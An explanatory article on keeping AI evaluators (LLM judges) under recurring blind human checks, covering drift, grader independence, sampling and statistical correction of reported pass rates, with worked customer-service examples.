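# Requiring a recent human check before an AI evaluator may be used

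## What the rule requires and why an AI evaluator needs rechecking

An AI evaluator is an AI model that grades the work of another system or of people, either on a scale or as pass or fail. Researchers mostly call it an "LLM judge", after the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots, and sometimes an "autograder". Under a recency rule, an AI evaluator may grade only while a recent human check is still valid. In a human check, people grade a set of items without seeing the AI evaluator's verdicts, and someone then compares the two sets of grades. If the grades differ too much, or if the check is too old, people take over the grading or it stops.

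An AI evaluator is easy to build. A developer writes a prompt with instructions, a rubric (the written criteria for a good answer) and the item to grade, and a model returns a verdict, often with a reason. The item may be a chatbot's reply, a summary, a piece of code or a school essay. Because the evaluator combines a model and a prompt, changing either can change the grades.

People use AI evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared AI evaluators with a small pilot group of non-experts, three for each of two tasks. On school essays, the best AI evaluator's grades were closer to the experts' grades than the non-experts' were. On biology questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. By the researchers' own rough estimate, that AI evaluator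 cost over a thousand times less in time and money. Even at the wages of crowd-work websites, the people would have cost more than 400 times as much. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that wrote hundreds of thousands of short recommendation texts a week, too many for people to grade.

An AI evaluator's grades are useful only if they resemble the grades people would give, and in some known ways they do not. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several biases. AI evaluators tend to give higher marks to models of their own family, and they can favour longer answers or answers with certain keywords. The paper therefore advises testing an AI evaluator on the specific task before relying on it. Dev and colleagues likewise urge developers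 to validate against domain experts before deployment. But a check before deployment happens only once. Kong and colleagues object that most work treats the AI evaluator as finished at that point, and they say an evaluator that agrees well with people at launch will not stay that way.

### The parts of the rule

Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot, the evaluated system, gives 100,000 answers a week. An AI evaluator passes or fails each answer, and managers watch the weekly pass rate. A recency rule for this company has to specify who the human graders are, which answers they grade and how many, and how closely the AI evaluator must match their grades to pass the check. It also has to set a validity period, which is how long the evaluator may be used after passing, and list the triggers, such as a model update, that end this period early. Finally, it has to provide a fallback for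 when no valid check exists.

The graders can work on a fresh sample of recent answers, which shows how the AI evaluator handles what customers ask now. The company can also keep a fixed anchor set of older answers with their original human grades, and have the AI evaluator grade those answers repeatedly. Because the set never changes, a lasting shift in the verdicts on it points to a change in the AI evaluator.

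Under such a rule, three experienced support agents might grade 300 answers from the past week. The AI evaluator would have to pass at least 90% of the answers they pass and fail at least 75% of the answers they fail. Success would buy 60 days of use, and a new model version, an edited prompt or a new refund policy would end the period on the spot. After a failed or lapsed check the agents would grade a sample by hand, and managers would take their pass rate from that until the AI evaluator passed a new check and so gained recertification. (The figures are invented, to give the rule a shape.)

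Some triggers for a recheck come from outside the company. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited twelve AI essay graders, but one became unavailable partway through when its provider closed off the older version. A company in that position needs a fallback the same day, and a human check on whatever model it picks as a replacement.

Practitioners already do much of this informally. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a hamel.dev guide drawn from work with more than 30 companies, describes repeating the human review at regular intervals and after any material change, such as a model update. The writer chooses the timing by judgment, and the guide suggests relying more on human grading where agreement stays poor. Under a recency rule, a busy team that skips a review loses permission to use its AI evaluator, whereas under informal practice it can keep using it.

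### Full human review, scalable oversight and "human baselines"

A recency rule takes much less human work than reviewing every output. At one minute per answer, reading 100,000 answers a week takes about 1,670 hours, the work of about 42 full-time graders, while reading a sample of 300 takes one person five hours. But the company gives up the chance for a reviewer to stop a bad reply before the customer sees it. The human check only estimates how often the AI evaluator errs, and its errors between checks go uncaught.

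Scalable oversight also starts from a shortage of human attention. It covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge unaided, usually with the help of other AI systems. Writers stress different halves of that definition, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two of them. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, written mostly at the AI company Anthropic, were concerned with systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". One method they discuss is debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits* finds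 no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

Requiring a recent human check is more useful when people can grade individual items reliably but have too many to grade. Support agents, for example, can tell a good refund answer from a bad one, but they cannot read 100,000 of them. If people cannot reliably grade even a single item, they have no sound reference to check the AI evaluator against, so passing the check proves little.

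A human check can also be confused with a "human baseline". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence, a human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The framework proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, uses the term the same way and requires a report to give the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Dev and colleagues apply the term to the accuracy of their non-expert graders. In each case, the human score is compared with the AI's own score. In a human check, people grade the test instead of taking it, and their grades are the standard the AI evaluator has to meet.

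### What can move after a passed check

A passed check ages because the evaluated system, the AI evaluator and the human standard can all move after it.

The chatbot changes whenever its developers release a new version, and its answers also change when customers ask new kinds of questions, such as about a product that the help pages barely cover. If the share of answers that deserve a pass falls from 80% to 70%, that is label drift, a change over time in the mix of correct labels. The company bought the AI evaluator to report such falls, so label drift alone doesn't mean the grading is faulty. It can still make an old check less reliable, because new questions bring kinds of answers on which nobody has compared the AI evaluator with people.

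Evaluator drift is a change over time in how the AI evaluator grades the same items. A common cause is an update by the provider. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the provider usually serves the grading model over the internet, through a connection called an API, and can replace the version without announcing it. The company using the evaluator can also cause drift by editing the scoring prompt. When Li swapped one of Google's Gemini models for another as the grader, verdicts became more lenient by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, on both of the text collections in the study. Sunkavalli found larger shifts in an audit of five changes from one model version to another. All five altered how severely the AI evaluator marked the essays, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched versions between one year's essays and the next could record a drop of that size even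 if the students' writing had not changed.

The human standard changes when, for example, the company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. An answer promising a refund on day 20, correct under the old policy, is now wrong. This is concept drift, a change over time in which label is correct for the same kind of item. With the old policy still in its prompt, the AI evaluator keeps passing the answer as consistently as before. Graders also revise their views without any change of policy. The guide on hamel.dev describes an expert at the software company Honeycomb who read an AI evaluator's written critiques and realised that he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently.

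"Judge drift" can mean different things in the literature. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a loss of agreement with people that comes from changes in user behaviour, the application's policies or the mix of cases, while the judge itself stays fixed. Li uses it for a change in the judge. Both are good reasons to repeat a human check, but they call for different repairs, and telling them apart requires separate measurements, above all on a fixed anchor set.

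### A false improvement

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well an AI evaluator's pass/fail verdicts match people's. Sensitivity is the share of the items people pass that the evaluator also passes, and specificity is the share of the items people fail that it also fails. Suppose people would pass 80% of the chatbot's 100,000 weekly answers, and the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Now suppose its specificity falls to 0.60, perhaps after an unannounced update, and nothing else changes.

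| Answers per week | Specificity 0.80 | Specificity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers it passes | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Good answers it fails | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Bad answers it fails | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Bad answers it passes | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Reported pass rate | 80% | 84% |

The chatbot's quality has not changed, but the managers' chart has gone up four points. About 9.5% of the answers the AI evaluator passes are now bad, up from 5%.

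The relation behind the table appears in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

reported pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the first column that gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80, and in the second 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. The first result equals the true rate only because 4,000 wrong failures happen to cancel 4,000 wrong passes. Lee and colleagues warn that improvements measured this way may come from the AI evaluator's errors instead of from a better model. They show how to correct the reported rate using estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a human check. The correction depends on the accuracy of those estimates, so if the company used figures from before the update, it would still believe the model had improved.

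The same fall in specificity can also hide a decline in answer quality. With specificity at 0.60, the chart would still show 80% if the true pass rate had dropped to about 73%. Managers would not see that the number of bad answers had risen from 20,000 a week to more than 27,000.

The assumed specificity of 0.60 is higher than that of any model tested in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The study had fourteen language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts where these were available. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

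Overall agreement with people hides low specificity. In the chatbot example, specificity falls by 20 percentage points, but agreement falls only from 92% to 88%. In the data of Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so an AI evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. An evaluator that marked every item valid without reading it would agree with them slightly more often, 92.5% of the time.

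## Choosing human graders and keeping them independent of the AI

Human graders are independent of an AI evaluator when they would have given the same grades if it had never existed. In practice, this means they grade without seeing its verdicts, do not ask another AI for the answer, and do not work for the team whose evaluator is being tested. Someone outside that team also has to choose the items to be graded.

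Breaking these conditions usually raises measured agreement, so an AI evaluator that should fail its human check can pass. Suppose the customer-service company's evaluator still has a sensitivity of 0.95, but its specificity has slipped to 0.60. The company requires a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.75. Among 300 sampled answers, 240 are good and 60 are bad. The evaluator wrongly fails 12 of the good ones and wrongly passes 24 of the bad ones. Careful graders who worked without seeing its verdicts would find all 36 mistakes, and the evaluator would fail the check. But if the graders see the verdicts and go along with half of each kind of mistake, they fail 54 answers, 42 of which the evaluator also failed. Its measured specificity is then 42/54, or 0.78, so it passes.

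### Seeing the verdict first

Real graders can be at least this suggestible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about covid and vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags in the unaided group and 81–87% in the groups that saw them, depending on how the screen presented them.

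The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human tags using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tags and wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against people who had read its suggestions, although its tags were the same both times. The suggestions did not save time either. Workers who saw them took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, partly because they had an extra question to answer, while unaided workers took 54.

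Agreement among graders does not show that they are judging independently of the AI. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on only 8% of its tags when they worked unaided, but on 38% when the tags were already highlighted on the screen. A manager who saw only the higher figure might conclude that the graders had become more reliable.

Tagging conversations takes interpretation, and these workers were not specialists. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested professionals on a task with a clear answer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, with each of its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always three points off, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a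 colleague or an AI, then asked the teacher to grade the work.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had proposed it, and by 1.6 if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference. Graders who see an AI evaluator's verdicts may therefore be especially likely to miss cases where the evaluator wrongly fails a good answer.

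Removing the "AI" label would not make it safe to show a verdict. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still missed by 1.4 points on the harsh version and 1.9 on the generous one, with the answer practically in front of them. (No group graded without a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of that error the proposal caused.)

The design of the grading form can also affect how many errors graders catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the figures they rejected let more wrong figures stand. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A form that requires a written reason only for a fail creates a similar temptation to pass, even if the grader never sees the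 AI's verdict, so it is better to ask for a reason every time or not at all.

Blinding is easy because the software only has to withhold the AI's verdict until the human grader's grade is locked. The order matters even for experienced professionals. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

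But any form must show graders the answer under review, which an AI wrote. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging answers outside their expertise, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew that the AI was right most of the time. In the first study, 192 people chose between two answers to each question, before and after questioning an AI whose own first guess was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, so they would have done better to copy the AI's guess. In the second, 106 freelancers researched each of 48 questions online for about 20 minutes, at $17.50 a question. Their accuracy was 73–74%, compared with 75% for the AI's answers. The research also made them more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

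Time and money did not make up for missing knowledge. If the customer-service company used graders who didn't know its refund policy, they would probably come to pass any answer that sounded competent. Graders need to be able to judge an answer from their own knowledge or from the policy itself, and it would help not to tell them how often the chatbot is right.

### Graders who use AI themselves

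A grader who never sees the AI evaluator's verdict can still paste the item into a chatbot. If the chatbot and the evaluator run on the same model, the human check compares that model with itself. Using a different model is only somewhat better. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's tags but only 0.44 against tags from unaided people.

Some paid online workers use AI covertly, and how many do so depends heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. By these measures, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used it. None of those on Prolific admitted it, although the survey promised that the answer would not affect their pay. *Chatbots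 Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate on Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants between May and July 2025, despite measures to deter AI use.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had run crowd studies with free-text answers said they had seen AI-written responses. The most experienced researchers reported such responses more often, which suggests that others had missed them.

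These figures come from tasks with written answers, whereas a pass/fail grade takes only a click. Graders therefore have less work to hand over to a chatbot, but they also leave less evidence if they use one, because they can read its opinion without pasting anything into the form. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* reports that a spokeswoman for Mercor, a company that hires contractors to train and rate AI models, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), with about 3,000 participants, includes data labelling and should give a more direct estimate.

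The damage depends on the share of grades that human graders copy from chatbots. In the worst case, the chatbots always give the same verdict as the AI evaluator. If graders then copied 8% of their grades, the company's faulty evaluator would score 0.63 on specificity instead of 0.60 and still fail. If they copied 83.7%, it would score 0.92 and pass easily.

Technical barriers help less than the choice of people. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave low-quality answers such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked not to use AI were suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked, but the groups were too small to prove much. A company that uses its own staff can also have them grade on machines without chatbot access and mix in a few answers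 that popular chatbots are known to misjudge.

### Who runs the check and who picks the items

A team that wants to protect its launch can get a flattering result without cheating if the people who wrote the AI evaluator's prompt also do the human grading. They know what they meant by "helpful" and will read the rubric the same way when they grade. Their agreement with the evaluator then shows that it follows their reading, which may differ from the support agents' reading.

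*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) shows how ordinary it is for a team to check its own AI evaluator. The team used an AI model to sort research ideas into categories, and two of the researchers checked its labels on the same 150 papers they had used to calibrate the categories. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.93, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labels may well be good, but outsiders checking different papers would have been a harder test.

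Rechecking disputed answers can also bias the human grades toward the AI evaluator's. If the graders and the evaluator disagree on 30 answers and a senior colleague rechecks only those, any grade the colleague changes can only raise agreement, and nobody re-examines the answers on which the graders and the evaluator made the same mistake. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how easily language models accept false claims, used a better procedure. Two people independently graded 60 replies from shuffled sheets that did not reveal the experimental condition. A third grader then received ten replies on which the first grader had differed from an automated grader and ten on which the two people already agreed. The sheet didn't identify which were which, so the third grader had no reason to favour the machine. One of the three graders was an author, a weakness that a company could avoid by using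 someone who works on another product.

Easy items also make an AI evaluator look better than it is. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several AI models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models differed. A check built from texts the models label alike would produce excellent results but reveal little about how the evaluator handles the others. A check filled with hard cases would make the evaluator look worse than it is in daily use.

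Deliberately selecting responses for human grading can still be useful if the selection is disclosed. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two clinically trained experts graded responses without seeing the AI's labels. The researchers had used one AI judge's scores to choose responses with both high and low scores. They said the sample could test agreement across that range but not show how common each kind of response was. A human check that decides whether an AI evaluator stays in use needs someone outside the evaluator's team to select the responses.

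### Which graders, and how many

Independent graders also make mistakes, and these mostly count against the AI evaluator. If the company's evaluator were perfect and a single grader misjudged 10% of the 300 answers at random, the grader would fail 54 of the 60 bad answers and 24 of the 240 good ones. The evaluator would correctly pass those 24, so its measured specificity would be 54 out of 78, or 0.69, which is too low to pass the check.

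A majority vote of three such graders would raise the figure to about 0.90 if their errors were independent. They seldom are, because an answer that confuses one grader tends to confuse the others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had Prolific workers check facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time on average. With independent errors, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, but the actual vote, with about five ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater scored 87.7% on the same sentences, so a check that used the workers' vote as the answer key would often have counted the AI's correct ratings as errors.

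Hiring more crowd workers is therefore worth the money when the main problem is carelessness, but experts are a better use of it when the graders lack knowledge. Pay depends more on the minutes per item than on the kind of platform. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, one pass through 300 one-minute answers costs $75, while 300 questions at the freelancers' rate of $17.50 a question would cost $5,250.

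Experts also disagree with each other, as the 60% figure shows. A majority vote settles each case quickly but doesn't explain why the graders disagreed. An adjudicator, a further expert who decides disputed cases, takes longer but can discover gaps in the rubric, such as having no rule for partial refunds. The estimates below assume that grading takes one minute per answer and that graders disagree on 30 of the 300 answers. The adjudicator grades those 30, plus 30 undisputed answers mixed in as a blind control.

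| Standard for the check | Cost for 300 answers | When it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 5 hours, about $75 | Trying out the form and rubric |
| Majority of three crowd workers | 15 hours, about $225 | Anyone can judge the answer, but slips are common |
| One expert | 5 expert hours | Knowledge matters, cases are clear and a wrong result does little harm |
| Two experts and an adjudicator | 11 expert hours | The result decides whether the AI evaluator stays in use |
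| Later real-world outcome | Little grading time, but weeks of waiting | The outcome is clear and arrives well within the validity period |

A later outcome, such as whether the customer had to write again about the same problem, has the advantage of not depending on a grader's opinion. But some customers give up without complaining, and others write again after a good answer. Waiting 30 days for outcomes would also leave the result a month old before a 60-day validity period began. And outcomes stop being independent of the AI evaluator if the company acts on its verdicts, for example by phoning every customer whose answer it failed. For most companies, outcomes are more useful as an occasional test of the human graders.

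### AI help that leaves the check intact

Hiding the AI's output from human graders can reduce accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues used the AI rater's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high and sent the other 280 to people. On those 280, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Accuracy over the whole set was 89.3% with unaided graders and 91.3% when they could see search results and quotations that the AI had gathered. Showing them the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

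Graders who see an AI evaluator's reasoning can be less useful for checking it than unaided graders, even if their grades are more accurate. Suppose the evaluator is wrong on 12 answers out of 100. Graders who see its reasoning correct four of those mistakes, accept the other eight, and get everything else right. They are 92% accurate, which may well be better than unaided graders. But they agree with the evaluator on 96 answers, so the check shows 96% agreement for an evaluator that is right 88% of the time. Unaided graders might be wrong more often, but adding more of them can average out some of their separate mistakes. Adding graders can't average out mistakes that they all accepted from the evaluator.

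Graders are better helped by evidence they can examine, such as a policy document, a search tool or a program that runs the submitted code, than by a verdict, a score or an argument for one side, which they may simply agree with. The evidence should also come from outside the AI evaluator and the model behind it, since a model that overlooked the relevant policy page when grading may overlook it again when searching. The benefit can fade, however. As raters in the Google DeepMind study gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made their grading worse.

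A company that wants grades made both with and without AI help can collect them in two steps. The grader first records a grade without AI help, which the software locks for use in the human check. The grader then opens the AI's comments and may give a second grade, which the company uses to decide what to do about that customer. If second grades keep moving towards the AI evaluator's grades on answers where an adjudicator later finds the evaluator wrong, the comments are misleading the graders.

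## How many items humans must grade, and which ones

The number of answers people must grade depends on what the company wants to learn. Grading 59 answers can be enough to show that an AI evaluator disagrees with people less than 5% of the time, if it agrees with them on all 59. Measuring how well it catches bad answers can take more than a thousand.

### Samples with no errors, or only one

Financial auditors judge large sets of records from small samples. Suppose a share p of a company's invoices lack a manager's approval. A randomly drawn invoice is approved with probability 1 − p, and n randomly drawn invoices are all approved with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, 59 invoices would all be approved only 4.8% of the time. An auditor who draws 59 invoices and finds them all approved can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the company's invoices lack approval.

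An AI evaluator makes an error when its verdict on an item differs from the human grade. If humans grade n randomly chosen items and find no errors, the evaluator's error rate is below p with confidence 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 items without an error, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300.

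A single disagreement fails the evaluator, and even good evaluators occasionally disagree with people. An evaluator with a 1% error rate, well below the 5% limit, would fail the 59-answer check 45% of the time. The company can grade more answers and allow one error. The probability of at most one error in n answers is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), where p is the error rate. With p at 5%, this probability first drops below 5% when n reaches 93. The evaluator with a 1% error rate would fail that check 24% of the time.

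Perfect agreement with human grades on a small sample is weak evidence that an evaluator is accurate. If it makes no errors on 30 items, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests adding two imaginary items in such cases, one that the evaluator wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, so that later calculations don't treat the evaluator as perfect.

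Even before its specificity fell, the customer-service company's evaluator disagreed with people on 8% of answers, so it would pass a zero-error check on 59 answers less than 1% of the time. A zero-error check makes more sense for rare and serious mistakes, such as approving an answer that reveals another customer's address. If the evaluator rejects all 59 answers of this kind, the company can say with 95% confidence that the evaluator misses fewer than 5% of such answers. But real examples are scarce, so staff would probably have to write most of the 59, and the result would cover only the kinds of leak they thought of.

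### Bad answers are scarce in a random sample

Specificity depends only on the answers that people fail, which can be scarce. If people would fail 10% of the chatbot's answers, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 of them. The 95% margin of error on a specificity of 0.80 is then 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30), or 0.14, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. The other 270 answers help estimate only sensitivity, which the company would know to within 0.03.

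| Share of answers that deserve a fail | Bad answers in a random 300 | Margin on a specificity of 0.80 | Random answers needed for ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | ±0.10 | about 310 |
| 10% | 30 | ±0.14 | about 615 |
| 5% | 15 | ±0.20 | about 1,230 |

As the chatbot improves, bad answers become rarer, so people must grade more answers to find out whether the AI evaluator would notice a bad one. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many grades. If 10% of answers are bad, a margin of ±0.05 would require grading about 2,460 answers, or 41 hours of work at one minute each.

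### Choosing more of the items that matter

In stratified sampling, the company divides the answers into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It can take more from the groups where it expects to learn more. It can group the answers by the AI evaluator's verdicts, since humans haven't graded them yet. An obvious way to find more bad answers is to oversample those the evaluator failed.

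Take the week before the evaluator's decline, when 20% of answers deserved a fail and specificity was 0.80. The company has people grade 200 answers that the evaluator passed and 100 that it failed:

| AI evaluator's verdict | Answers that week | Graded by people | People pass | People fail | Each graded answer represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80,000 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 400 answers |
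| Fail | 20,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 200 answers |

The company deliberately oversampled answers that the evaluator had failed, so each graded answer must be weighted by the number of answers it represents. The sample contains 90 bad answers, and the evaluator caught 80 of them. Those 80 represent 16,000 answers and the 10 it missed represent 4,000, so specificity is 16,000/20,000, or 0.80. Without the weights, it would be overestimated at 80/90, or 0.89.

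After this reweighting, the margin is still about ±0.10, no better than with 300 answers drawn at random. The evaluator had already caught the extra bad answers. The failures it missed are all among the answers it passed, and the sample included only 10 of these missed failures.

Grouping answers by something that predicts where the bad ones are, such as topic, works better. Suppose 10% of all answers should fail, but the share is 40% among 20,000 answers about billing and only 2.5% among the other 80,000. Grading 140 billing answers and 160 others would turn up about 60 bad ones, twice as many as a random sample of the same size. If specificity is 0.80 in both groups, the margin shrinks from ±0.14 to ±0.11. A random sample would need about 470 answers to reach that margin. The saving is useful but smaller than the doubling of bad answers suggests, because only four of the 60 come from the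 larger group. Each of those four represents 500 answers, so a different verdict on one of them would move the estimated specificity by five percentage points.

More elaborate selection can also help. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues proposed seven ways of choosing items for human grading. At best, these methods estimated the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, 41% more precisely than random sampling did. Whatever the method, the company needs to record each item's chance of selection, or it can't reweight the results.

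### Correcting the reported pass rate

Once the company has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the AI evaluator's pass rate to the true one. The starting point is the earlier equation for the reported pass rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate turns it into:

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives:

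true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In the running example, the evaluator's specificity had fallen to 0.60 and the managers' chart had risen from 80% to 84%. Correcting the 84% with fresh figures gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44/0.55, or 80%, so the improvement was false. Using the old specificity of 0.80 gives 0.64/0.75, or 85.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 84%.

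The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human grades. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. At a J of 0.55, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate. Most of the models that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback had a J of about 0.2, where the same error would become five points.

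An evaluator's J can also differ between the systems it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI evaluators mark answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. A second evaluator showed a similar gap. A comparison that used the same sensitivity and specificity figures for both models confidently favoured the less accurate one. On mathematics questions, where the gaps were smaller, the corrections worked relatively well.

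A company comparing an old chatbot with its replacement could make the same mistake. People should grade some answers from both versions, at least until the company knows that the evaluator treats them alike.

### When human grades alone are better

The corrected rate is uncertain because its ingredients are. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of uncertainty in one confidence interval:

variance = [reported × (1 − reported) / N + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / B + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / G] / J²

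N is the number of answers the AI evaluator graded, and B and G are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human check. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For small samples, the method first adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts used to calculate sensitivity, and does the same for specificity.

With 100,000 AI verdicts a week, the first term is practically zero, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 human grades. The corrected pass rate has a margin of about ±4.0 percentage points at a specificity of 0.80 and ±6.0 at 0.60. If the company ignored the AI evaluator and reported only that its agents passed 80% of a random 300 human-graded answers, the margin would be ±4.5. Once specificity has fallen to 0.60, the company would therefore get a more precise pass rate from the human grades alone.

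Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and below 0.85, the correction can't beat human grading at any pass rate. The minimum is 0.85 when half of the answers are good. By the same formula, it rises to 0.89 when 80% are good and to 0.93 when 90% are.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough. The stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer, and newer models may do better. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a model qualifies depends on the task as well as the model.

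A better mix of good and bad answers in the human check can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot, for example ten answers of each kind, to get rough values of sensitivity and specificity. They then set the numbers by this rule:

B / G ≈ (1 / reported rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For the company's evaluator before its decline, the ratio is 0.25 × √(0.20/0.05), or one half. The 300 grades are therefore best split between 100 bad answers and 200 good ones, where random sampling would supply 60 and 240. This split reduces the margin only from ±4.0 to ±3.8 points. To get it, the company would also need a stock of answers that people had already failed, and the evaluator would have to grade those the same way it grades current bad answers.

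Rating scales require more human grades. For each rating that people give on a five-point scale, the company has to estimate how often the evaluator gives each of the five ratings to the same answers, which makes a table of 25 entries. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used ratings if there are too few human grades to fill the table.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses the same human grades without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trustworthy measurements. For the chatbot's pass rate, it works as follows:

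1. The AI evaluator grades all 100,000 answers and passes 84%.
2. People grade a random 300 of them and pass 240, or 80%.
3. The company looks up the evaluator's verdicts on the same 300. It passed 252, or 84%, so it was too generous by four points on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this difference the rectifier.
4. The company subtracts the four points from the 84% in step 1 and gets 80%.

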